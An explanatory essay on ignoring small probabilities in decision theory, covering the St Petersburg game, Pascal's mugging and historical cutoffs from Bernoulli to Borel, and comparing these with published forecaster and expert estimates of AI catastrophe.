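# Cutoffs for ignoring small probabilities, and where estimates of AI catastrophe fall against them

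## What does it mean to ignore a small probability?

Probability discounting is a family of views in decision theory on which a decision-maker treats sufficiently unlikely possibilities as if they could not happen. Every such view needs a cutoff, and treating a probability below the cutoff as zero is called rounding down. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1714 to address a puzzle about gambling, and philosophers took it up again in the 2010s. It also offers a way to set aside warnings of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome caused by AI, if the probability of catastrophe is below the cutoff.

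### Expected value

The standard rule, from which probability discounting departs, is to choose the option with the highest expected value. To find an option's expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Petra Kosonen compares two charities. Charity A is certain to save one life, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of B is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, against 1 for A, so maximising expected value favours B even though B will probably achieve nothing. Decision theorists often do the same calculation with utility, a measure of how preferable an outcome is, instead of lives or money, and call the result expected utility.

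One defence of the rule looks to the long run. A donor who faces this choice a thousand times and picks B every time can expect about ten successes, and will save more people than a donor who always picks A with a probability above 99.9%. But Kosonen also describes a Charity Z, which has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. Its expected value is again 10 lives. A donor who had picked Z once a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a 4 in a billion chance of saving anyone at all. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, observes that the long-run argument turns against the rule in cases like this: if the reason to maximise expected value is that doing so almost certainly works out best, that reason is missing where it almost certainly works out worse. (A second defence derives the rule from axioms about consistent preferences, and does not depend on repetition.)

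### The St Petersburg game

The trouble with expected value first appeared in a letter of 9 September 1713 from Nicolaus Bernoulli to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a French mathematician who wrote on games of chance. Richard Pulskamp translated the exchange as Bernoulli and Montmort's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In Bernoulli's game, one player throws a die until a six comes up. The other pays him 1 coin if the six comes on the first throw, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling with each throw. Bernoulli asked what the game is worth.

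Bernoulli called the game's value x. With probability 1/6, the first roll is a six and the game pays 1 coin. With probability 5/6, the player faces the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. So x = (1/6) × 1 + (5/6) × 2x, which gives x = −1/4. The game seems to have a negative value even though it can only pay out. Bernoulli suggested that one might read the result as a quantity "more than infinity", and noted that summing the series directly also gives an infinite expectation.

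Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, simplified the game in 1728 by using a coin. If the first head comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the player receives 2ⁿ⁻¹ coins. Each possible ending adds half a coin to the expected value, and since there is no last ending, the sum ½ + ½ + ½ + … grows without limit. Modern versions, such as that in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, start the prize at $2, so each term is 1 instead. Judged by expected value, the game is worth any price, yet Bernoulli and Cramer agreed that nobody of good sense would pay even 20 coins to play. A player who pays 20 coins profits only if the first head comes on the sixth toss or later, which happens 1 time in 32.

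Cramer's own solution was that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from a gigantic sum of money than from a somewhat smaller but still enormous one. If he values every prize above 2²⁴ coins (about 16.8 million) at just 2²⁴, the game is worth 13 coins. If pleasure instead grows with the square root of the sum, the fair price drops below 3 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published a similar theory in 1738. This is a good account of money, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the prize could be something that may not lose its value as it accumulates. Kosonen, following the philosopher Bradley Monton, suggests days of life.

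### Pascal's mugging

The St Petersburg game has infinitely many possible endings, but a similar problem can arise without infinity. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. This number is finite, but even the much smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Yudkowsky was asking how an AI would respond if it gave lower probabilities to more complicated hypotheses. The stranger's story is complicated, so its probability is tiny. But adding a symbol to the threat increases the number of victims far more than it complicates the story, so the probability falls too slowly to compensate. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

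*Pascal's mugging* (Nick Bostrom, 2009) turns the case into a dialogue with explicit numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger both has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal break even in expectation, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, minus the one day the money would have bought. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

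If Pascal makes a mistake, it may be in the probability he assigns. Kosonen cites the philosopher Peter Baumann, who argues that belief in the mugger should fall faster than the promised payoff rises. Bostrom's Pascal follows this rule at first, while the mugger is still offering money. He allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet and a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times. If the same holds for every promise, no offer is good enough. But it is hard to see why it must always hold, and if Pascal's probability stops falling at some point above zero, the mugger can persuade him by promising a large enough payoff.

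The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that the term applies only when large stakes come with a very small probability, but that people sometimes misapply it to any argument with large stakes.

### Fanaticism

Paying the mugger is an instance of what philosophers call fanaticism. Kosonen defines this as the view that for any probability p above zero and any finite good u, there is some larger good U such that a probability p of getting U, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting u for certain. Her thesis adds a matching claim about harms, that a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome is worse than a certain, lesser harm. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be must accept the first claim, since U only has to exceed u/p.

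Fanaticism has serious defenders, even though the word sounds like an accusation. A case that Kosonen takes from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas helps explain its appeal. You have one year to live. The devil offers you ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. You accept. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², which is ten times the life for about 0.1% less chance of getting it. Each further trade has the same terms and looks just as good. After 50,000 trades, you have a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you will almost certainly die immediately.

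This argument for fanaticism rests on two assumptions. The first is that a big enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. The second is that betterness is transitive, so if each deal is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Both assumptions are attractive, but avoiding fanaticism requires giving up one of them. Someone who puts a ceiling on utility gives up the first, because near the ceiling no increase in utility is big enough to make up for the drop in probability. Someone who adopts a cutoff also gives up the first, because one of the trades takes the probability below the cutoff and makes the prize worthless.

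### Bernoulli's proposal and its revival

In a letter to Montmort of 20 February 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli concluded that the value of a gamble is not always its average payoff, because cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they would pay. He applied this to ordinary lotteries too, and thought a ticket was worth less than its share of the prize money when there were a great many tickets and only one or two big prizes. Montmort was reluctant to give up the rule that a gamble is worth its average payoff. He promised a proper reply, but at the end of 1716 he was still asking for more time.

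Bernoulli came back to the idea in 1728, when Cramer sent him the solution about money. He objected that it gave the wrong reason for refusing to pay 20 coins. In his view, people refuse because they regard the loss as practically certain and the big win as practically impossible, and the difference between ten million coins and a hundred million doesn't affect their decision. Besides this psychological claim, he had a normative question in mind, as he told Daniel Bernoulli in 1732, about what one player fairly owes another for a place in the game. The pleasure the winnings would bring seemed irrelevant to him. He was much less sure where to put the cutoff, though he tried out 1 in 32.

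Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, revived the proposal and named it Nicolausian discounting. He argues that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility will, with high probability, end up needlessly poor and close to death. He concludes that they should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities attached to them. ("Discounting" usually means giving something less weight, as when economists discount the future, but here it means giving it no weight.) Kosonen contrasts Monton, who thinks rationality requires this, with Nicholas Smith, who argued in 2014 that rationality merely permits it. Monton conceded that he did not yet have a fully worked-out decision theory.

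### Naive Discounting

The simplest way to make the proposal exact is the one Kosonen calls Naive Discounting. Choose a cutoff t. Drop every outcome whose probability is below t. The remaining probabilities now add up to less than 1, so divide each of them by their total, and then take the expected value as usual:

EVₜ = Σ pᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ, with both sums taken over the outcomes for which pᵢ ≥ t

Suppose a stranger offers a 1 in 10¹² chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives in exchange for one certain death. The expected value of accepting is 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ − 1 = 999 lives, so someone who maximises expected value accepts. Any cutoff above 10⁻¹² removes the outcome in which the lives are saved. The probability that one person dies and nobody is saved, already very nearly 1, becomes exactly 1 after rescaling. Accepting is then worth −1 and refusing is worth 0, so someone who applies the cutoff refuses. They would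 still refuse if the stranger raised the offer to 10¹⁰⁰ lives, because the number of lives saved never enters the calculation.

Applied to the other cases, with three cutoffs picked purely for illustration, the formula gives these results:

| Cutoff | Value of Cramer's coin game | Devil's trades accepted | Stranger's offer (1 in 10¹²) | Bostrom's mugger (1 in 10¹⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | All | Pay | Pay |
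| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 24.5 coins | 34,521 | Pay | Refuse |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5 coins | 13,808 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5 coins | 6,904 | Refuse | Refuse |

Any cutoff makes the coin game's value finite, and that value rises slowly as the cutoff falls. The cutoff has to be as low as about 1 in 1.1 trillion before the game is worth the 20 coins that Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay. A cutoff is less effective against the devil's trades, because it rules out only those that would take your chance below it. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, you turn down trade number 13,809, but by then you have already swapped your year for a one-in-a-million chance of something longer.

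The formula also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If a raffle has a million tickets, each with a different prize, a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 excludes every outcome, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Cibinel (2023) presses this problem in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, arguing that some gambles consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody would want to ignore. Kosonen suggests counting equally good outcomes as one, and lowering the cutoff if it still excludes everything. That handles most practical cases, including the raffle, but the cutoff then varies with the gamble.

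### Two probabilities to hold against a cutoff

The stranger's offer involves only one small probability, that paying saves the lives. A disaster usually involves two probabilities: that it happens, and that a given action prevents it. Kosonen's thesis describes a case in which the two are very different. An asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, and there are many defence systems, each with a minute chance of deflecting it and a small cost to fire. Suppose the chance of impact is 99% if nobody acts, each system has a 1 in 10 million chance of success, and the cutoff is 1 in a million. Nobody would round the chance of impact down to zero. But each operator who compares her own system's chance of success with the cutoff would round that down to zero and not fire. With thirty million independent systems, firing them all would have had about a 95% chance of deflecting the asteroid.

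People have used both numbers to argue for neglecting existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a summary of Kosonen's work, calls these arguments the Low Risks Argument (the catastrophe is too improbable to matter) and the No Difference Argument (our chance of changing whether it happens is too small to matter). Kosonen rejects both, but one could succeed where the other fails. Suppose that AI catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 100, and that one person's career would lower it by 1 in 100 million. If the cutoff is 1 in a million, the probability of catastrophe is ten thousand times the cutoff, while the career's effect on it is a hundredth of the cutoff. The cutoff therefore gives that person a reason to disregard the risk only if she should compare it with her career's effect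 rather than with the probability of catastrophe.

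## What cutoffs have been proposed?

Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1 in 32 is the highest of the well-known cutoffs, and the lowest have too many zeros to write out. The cutoffs vary this much partly because they were proposed as answers to two different questions: which possibilities a person may leave out of a decision, and which events will never happen. One can accept an answer to the first question and not the second. According to Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), which surveys three centuries of work on the St Petersburg game, the statistician Bruno de Finetti tolerated neglecting small probabilities in decisions but rejected the idea that improbable events have no bearing on the real world.

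### Moral certainty

The early authors took their vocabulary from Nicolaus's uncle, Jacob Bernoulli, whose *Ars Conjectandi* ("The Art of Conjecturing") came out in 1713. In Sung's English translation (*Translations from James Bernoulli*, 1966), something is morally certain if its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody could perceive the difference, and morally impossible if it is morally certain not to happen. So if 999/1000 is enough for moral certainty, anything with a probability of 1/1000 is morally impossible.

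"Moral" here has its late seventeenth-century meaning, which Neugebauer explains as based on opinion or belief, as opposed to strict reasoning. Descartes had used "morally certain" for whatever is certain enough for ordinary life. His example was people who have never been to Rome but don't doubt that it is a town in Italy, even though everyone who told them so could have been lying.

### Bets and courtrooms: 1 in 32 to 1 in 1,000

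Nicolaus derived his 1 in 32 from how people behave, in a letter to Cramer of July 1728 (translated by Pulskamp). Suppose a man of good sense won't pay 20 coins for Cramer's coin game because he is sure he would win less than 20. The first prize above 20 is 32, so he must consider every prize of 32 coins or more morally impossible. His chance of winning one of those prizes is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32. He therefore treats a probability of 1/32 as zero and a probability of 31/32 as certainty.

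Nicolaus then used this number to calculate the game's value, and got two answers. If a probability of exactly 1/32 counts as nothing, the 16-coin prize is ignored, because that is its probability. The four remaining prizes each add half a coin, so the game is worth 2 coins. If only probabilities below 1/32 count as nothing, the 16-coin prize stays in and the game is worth 2½ coins, the value he gave Daniel Bernoulli in 1732. In this second version, the player ignores any game that lasts more than five tosses. The most likely of these, a six-toss game, has a probability of 1/64, which is probably why Neugebauer gives Nicolaus's cutoff as 1/64.

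Neugebauer also tested whether people behave as Nicolaus supposed. He asked subjects how much they would pay for shortened versions of the game, each with a different maximum prize. The subjects offered the same amount for every version that allowed more than six tails in a row. He concluded that they were ignoring outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less.

Jacob Bernoulli wanted a fixed cutoff so that judges, who would have to follow it in every case, couldn't favour one side. He argued that complete certainty is rarely available, so in practice people have to treat what is morally certain as if it were absolutely certain. He wanted magistrates to fix by authority how much certainty this takes, and he suggested two possible standards, 99/100 and 999/1000, which correspond to cutoffs of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. He didn't derive either standard or choose between them.

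Jacob used the stricter standard in his own examples. In one, a notary may have backdated a contract. Hardly one notary in fifty would dare, so the contract seems about 98% likely to be authentic. But this notary has a bad reputation and stood to make a large profit, and the contract records a loan of 10,000 gold pieces from someone who could scarcely have owned 100. Jacob calls the fraud morally certain and puts its probability at about 999/1000.

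He needed the same standard for his mathematics. He had proved that if you keep drawing pebbles from an urn and putting them back, the proportion of white ones you draw will almost certainly come close to the true proportion. But "almost certainly" needs a number before anyone can say how many draws are enough. Neugebauer reports that for Jacob's one worked example, with a standard of 1 in 1,000, the answer was more than 25,500 draws. Basel, where he lived, had fewer inhabitants than that. A less demanding standard would have required fewer draws. (Statisticians still choose a standard of this kind when they decide whether to reject a hypothesis. In 1925, Ronald Fisher suggested 5%, or 1 in 20, and Neugebauer treats this as a modern level of moral impossibility.)

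In 1764 the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert suggested that nobody would want to risk a fair amount of money on an outcome with a probability of 1/128 or less, however immense the prize. In the coin game, 1/128 is the chance that the first head comes on the seventh toss. The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz proposed the same number for the same game in 1979, but Neugebauer notes that he did not justify it.

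### Everyday risks of death: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 144,768

The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon wanted a cutoff that would apply to every hope and fear, not just to gambling. He published his argument in 1777, and Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated it in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. Buffon argues that people fear death more than anything else, so if a certain chance of dying frightens nobody, an equal chance of anything else shouldn't affect anyone either.

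To find such a chance, he looked at mortality tables, which gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next 24 hours. Buffon chose this age because he thought reason had fully matured by then and experience had its full force. A healthy man of 56 doesn't fear that he will die today, and Buffon trusted his judgement. He concluded that any probability equal to or smaller than this man's chance of dying that day "must be regarded as zero", and rounded the number to 1 in 10,000.

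Buffon applied this to a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks. He argued that a man who buys a single ticket has no more reason to hope for the prize than to fear dying within the day, so his hope should be zero. If the man buys a ticket every day, Buffon said, it is an even bet that he will die before he wins.

Buffon anticipated two objections. The first was that people sometimes act as if they might die today. If a friend leaves a large sum with you, you write a note recording it that same day. Buffon replied that you do this to put your friend's mind at rest, not because you fear dying overnight. The second objection was that hope may begin at a lower probability than fear does, in which case a measure based on fear won't work for hope. Buffon answered that he was measuring the reasons for these feelings, not the feelings themselves, and that the only true measure of a reason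 to hope or to fear is its probability.

Daniel Bernoulli read Buffon's argument before it was published. In a letter of March 1762 he approved of the method but thought it led to 1 in 100,000. He reasoned that the mortality tables include people who are already ill, and who are not free from fear, so a healthy man's chance of dying today is smaller than the tables suggest. Buffon admitted that the odds for a healthy man might be a little longer than 10,000 to 1, but he saw hardly any need to go as far as 100,000. He said the difference, though very large, changed none of his main conclusions. Neugebauer mentions that the physicist Christiaan Huygens had also used 1 in 100,000, as the level at which evidence in physics is as good as a mathematical proof.

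Buffon proposed a higher cutoff for money, 1 in 1,000, because he thought the fear of death is much stronger than any feeling about winning or losing money. In the St Petersburg game, he ignored payoffs with a probability below 1/1,024. This leaves ten possible endings, each adding half a coin to the expected payout, for a total of 5 coins. He also had a child play the game 2,048 times. No game went past nine tosses, and the average payout was 4.9 coins.

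The Marquis de Condorcet, who had studied under d'Alembert, used death rates differently from Buffon. The cutoff that later writers credit to him is 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's risk of dying suddenly within a week and a 37-year-old's. The idea is that a man of 47 doesn't worry more about dying suddenly in the coming week than he did at 37, so he is ignoring the extra risk. This cutoff is about a fourteenth of Buffon's. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old actuarial treatise, remarks that Condorcet's method differed from Buffon's and "of course" gave a very different result.

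Condorcet may not have wanted anyone to treat small probabilities as zero. Neugebauer lists him among the critics of doing so, citing his 1785 book on the reliability of decisions by courts and assemblies. His number may be better understood as the amount of risk people can reasonably accept, for instance of a wrong verdict.

### One in a million and below

One proposal from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, is that nobody should dismiss a probability of one in a million or more as a case of Pascal's mugging. Unlike Buffon's cutoff, this one only identifies probabilities that people should not ignore. The proposal leaves open how to treat lower probabilities, though it describes 1 in 10 billion as seeming like a mugging and allows for the possibility of a different rule at 1 in 10⁶⁰.

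The argument for this boundary is that people already sensibly act on probabilities this small, and few would say they have fallen for Pascal's mugging. Pilots practise for engine failures, even though a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours and a failure almost never causes a crash. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance that one hits in a given century is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Many people also think it worthwhile to vote in elections with more than ten million voters, where the chance of casting the deciding vote can be below 1 in a million.

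The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill draw a similar lesson from seatbelts and helmets. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees with them that wearing a seatbelt is not fanatical, but denies that people should therefore make arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

In 1843 the French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot suggested using a market to find the cutoff. He would split the St Petersburg game into lottery tickets, each paying out only if the game lasted a particular number of tosses. He expected that nobody would buy the tickets for games longer than some number of tosses. As evidence, he cited the French state lottery, which had withdrawn a bet with a 1 in 44 million chance of winning because too few people placed it.

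In 2020, the philosopher Christian Tarsney derived a cutoff without rounding small probabilities down to zero. He started from the view that a person is required to prefer one option to another only if it stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Tarsney showed that when people are uncertain enough about how much value the world will contain regardless of what they do, many options with a higher expected value become dominant. But an option may not be dominant if its expected value is higher only because of a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, and then a person may refuse it. How tiny the chance must be depends on the spread of the background uncertainty relative to the value of the safer option. For practical purposes, Tarsney suggested a cutoff of about 1 in a billion.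 His result permits people to ignore smaller chances but doesn't require them to.

Monton, the philosopher who revived Nicolaus's proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, has a far lower cutoff. The number usually credited to him is 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶), roughly the chance of getting tails fifty times in a row. He offers it as his own cutoff and allows that other people's may differ.

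A cutoff this low hardly affects ordinary life. Someone who adopts it will still count the risk of dying today, which Buffon rounds down to zero, and the chance of winning any real lottery. With it, Cramer's coin game is worth about 25 coins. It also lets them ignore the offer from Bostrom's mugger, but only narrowly, since the probability in that case is a fifth of the cutoff.

### Events that never happen: Borel's scale

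Everyone discussed so far, except Huygens, was mainly concerned with what people should do. Someone who calls an event morally impossible can admit that it might happen but thinks it too unlikely to deserve attention. Neugebauer contrasts this with physical impossibility, the much stronger claim that sufficiently improbable events don't happen.

D'Alembert also made this stronger claim, holding that a run of a hundred tails is "metaphysically" possible but physically impossible. In 1768 he imagined 2¹⁰⁰ players each tossing a coin a hundred times, as many players as there are possible sequences. He said one could safely bet that none of them would get the same side every time. Cournot's example was a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but which nobody will ever see.

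Later mathematicians turned Cournot's remark into a principle with a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, an event with a very small probability happens rarely over many trials. In the strong form, it doesn't happen on a particular trial. The principle is meant to connect probability theory with the observable world, and Neugebauer names Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms, among those who saw it that way. For example, the claim that a coin is fair doesn't strictly rule out any sequence of tosses, not even a million heads. The claim becomes testable only if one is prepared to say that a million heads won't happen.

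The French mathematician Émile Borel did the most to put numbers on this idea. In a 1943 book, translated as *Probability and Life*, he stated a "single law of chance", under which events with a sufficiently small probability never occur. TalkOrigins Archive, a website about the controversy over evolution, quotes the main passages and goes through his arithmetic. His clearest example is a typist who knows no German, strikes the keys at random, and produces the complete works of Goethe. Borel admitted that "sufficiently small" was imprecise and that many cases are less clear than this one, so he worked out a separate cutoff for each of several scales.

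- **Human scale, 10⁻⁶.** Before the Second World War, Parisians had about a 1 in a million chance of dying in traffic on any given day, and went out anyway. Borel concluded that one person can neglect a probability of this size.
- **Terrestrial scale, 10⁻¹⁵.** Here he divided the human cutoff by the population of the world, which he took as roughly a billion: 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵. If a billion people each face a risk of 10⁻¹⁵, the chance that it happens to any of them is about 10⁻⁶. This means that humanity as a whole faces the same probability that a single person can neglect.
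- **Cosmic scale, 10⁻⁵⁰.** Borel wanted a number for the chance that a law of physics, such as Newton's mechanics, is wrong. He estimated that there are 10⁹ observable stars and that people could make 10²⁰ observations of them. Multiplying these gives 10²⁹, so an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ per observation would almost certainly never turn up. The cutoff is lower than this argument needs by a factor of 10²¹.

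Borel added a "supercosmic" scale, with a cutoff of 1 divided by a number with about ten billion zeros. He introduced it for a problem about whether a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in a container will separate, with all the oxygen in one half and all the nitrogen in the other. He gave the probability as 1 in 2ⁿ, where n is the number of atoms. To show how small this is, he imagined a larger universe containing as many copies of ours as ours has atoms, repeated the step up to a million levels, and did something similar with time. Even then, the gases wouldn't be expected to separate. Earlier, in 1930, he had said that probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ were negligible everywhere, according to Neugebauer.

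The best known of these numbers is 10⁻⁵⁰, mostly because of creationist writers, who cite it as "Borel's law" and argue that life could not have arisen by chance because the probability is lower. TalkOrigins Archive replies that no such mathematical theorem exists, and that Borel made each estimate for a particular physical problem. Borel discussed the origin of life in a 1950 book, and thought the probability too complex to calculate even to an order of magnitude. Both of his books were for general readers, but he may still have taken their contents seriously. *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale* (Bru, Bru and Chung, 2009) describes his habit of hiding his most interesting ideas where no one would expect them, and the 1950 book, a pocket-sized survey, contains his mathematical solution to the St Petersburg problem.

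Buffon's 1 in 10,000 is also partly a rule about belief, because he used it to decide when repeated experience makes something certain. He thought that if an event has an unknown but constant cause, each repetition doubles the odds that it will happen again. After fourteen in a row, the odds are 2¹⁴ (16,384) to 1, which is above 10,000 to 1, so a fifteenth occurrence is morally certain. He excluded games of chance, where past results don't affect the next one.

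### Authors who decline to name one number

In the letter where Nicolaus Bernoulli suggests a cutoff of 1 in 32, he also calls the limit "impossible to determine", because no clear line separates one small probability from the next. Someone who ignores a chance of 1 in 100, for example, has no good reason to take a chance of 1 in 99 seriously.

*On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* calls the fraction arbitrary and suggests that it may be useful for each man to work out what risk his own temperament allows him to disregard. Reinhard Selten, an economist who studied how people with limited abilities make decisions, took a similar view in 1998. Hey and colleagues quote him as saying that there will usually be no good theoretical reason to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰. Selten didn't think this was a reason against ignoring very small probabilities, and he objected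 to treating it as an unforgivable sin to describe something extremely improbable as having probability zero.

Nicholas Smith holds that rounding small probabilities down to zero is permissible, but his theory sets no single cutoff. He argues that for every decision there is some probability small enough to ignore, which can differ between decisions and between people. He compares this with tolerances in engineering. An engineer can't make a part exactly the right length, so the length only has to be right to within some margin, which depends on what the part is for.

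Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, proposes that you may ignore the chance of an event if you would expect it to happen less than once in your lifetime. The cutoff therefore depends on how often you take the risk. If you do something every day for eighty years, you do it about 29,000 times, so you may ignore anything with less than a 1 in 29,000 chance of happening each time. If you do it only once in your life, the rule lets you ignore any probability below 1. To allow for this, Sotala lets more cautious people set the limit below one expected occurrence.

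### The proposals in order

| Author | Date | Cutoff | Derivation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1728 | 1 in 32 | Chance of winning 32 coins or more in a game for which nobody sensible pays 20 | Decision: finding a fair price for a gamble |
| Jacob Bernoulli | 1713 | 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 | None; magistrates should choose | Decision: a fixed standard for judges |
| D'Alembert | 1764 | 1 in 128 | What people would risk money on | Decision: gambling |
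| Buffon, for money | 1777 | 1 in 1,000 | Feelings about money are weaker than the fear of death | Decision: valuing the St Petersburg game |
| Buffon, in general | 1777 | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | Decision: all hopes and fears; also belief |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1762 | 1 in 100,000 | Buffon's method, corrected for people already ill | Decision: as for Buffon |
| Condorcet | 1785 | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the weekly risks of sudden death for men aged 47 and 37 | Decision: a risk that people can accept |
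| Borel, human scale | 1943 | 1 in 10⁶ | Daily risk of dying in Paris traffic | Belief: what won't happen to one person |
| Effective altruism proposal | 2020s | 1 in 10⁶ | Risks against which people already take precautions | Decision: what nobody may dismiss as too small |
| Tarsney | 2020 | About 1 in 10⁹ | Uncertainty about how much value the world contains anyway | Decision: when a person may refuse a long shot |
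| Borel, terrestrial scale | 1943 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | Human cutoff divided by world population | Belief: what won't happen to anyone on Earth |
| Monton | 2019 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ | His own cutoff; about fifty tails in a row | Decision: avoiding fanaticism |
| Borel, cosmic scale | 1943 | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | Far below 1 divided by all possible observations of the stars | Belief: whether a law of physics could fail |
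| Borel, universal | 1930 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | Neugebauer reports none | Belief: what is negligible everywhere |

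## How low do published estimates of AI catastrophe go?

The lowest estimate for this century from people who spent weeks on the question is 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. It is the median answer of eleven forecasters whom researchers recruited for doubting that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Estimates for shorter periods go as low as 1 in 10,000, for the years up to 2030. Members of the public once gave a median of 1 in 30 million, but the same group had answered 2% when asked for a percentage.

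Some of these estimates are for human extinction, some for the death of a tenth of humanity, and some for a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

### The 2026 expert panel

Most of the low estimates with a stated method come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions. It runs a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. The institute gave them different scenarios for how fast AI would improve before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

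| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 0.08% is about 1 in 1,250, but it applies only to the next few years and only if progress is slow. To get an overall probability from the table, you have to decide how likely each scenario is. Treating the two as equally likely, and ignoring everything in between, gives 6% by 2100.

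A catastrophe by this definition could leave billions of people alive, so extinction should be less likely. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratio held in 2026, the slow scenario would imply about a 0.5% chance of extinction by 2100.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Superforecasters have usually given lower estimates of extinction than experts, but their higher estimate here suggests that general optimism about AI isn't the reason.

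### The 2022 tournament

The institute's earlier and better-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first made forecasts in private, then argued in teams on an online platform and revised their answers. The explanations that teammates found most useful won cash prizes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the results in a forecasting journal as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

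The superforecasters' final median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. The AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The two groups had started at 0.5% and 6%, and four months of argument brought them a little closer.

For the death of more than 10% of humanity, the medians were higher:

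| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters' 0.01% is the 1 in 10,000 mentioned above. It covers only about eight years, and their figure for the rest of the century is more than two hundred times higher. Quoting the 0.01% figure as the probability of AI catastrophe is therefore misleading unless the date is included.

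The medians also hide a lot of disagreement within each group. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the tournament's organisers also asked participants to predict each other's answers, hoping that doing this well required understanding the other side's arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the tournament's forecasts to assess whether scientific research is worth its dangers, compares participants by how well they did at this task. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

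*The Returns to Science* takes this as a sign that people who understand their opponents best tend to give lower estimates. That may be right, but there is another explanation for part of the pattern. Someone who estimates 32% and assumes that others think much as he does will guess their views badly because his own is unusual, whether or not it is correct.
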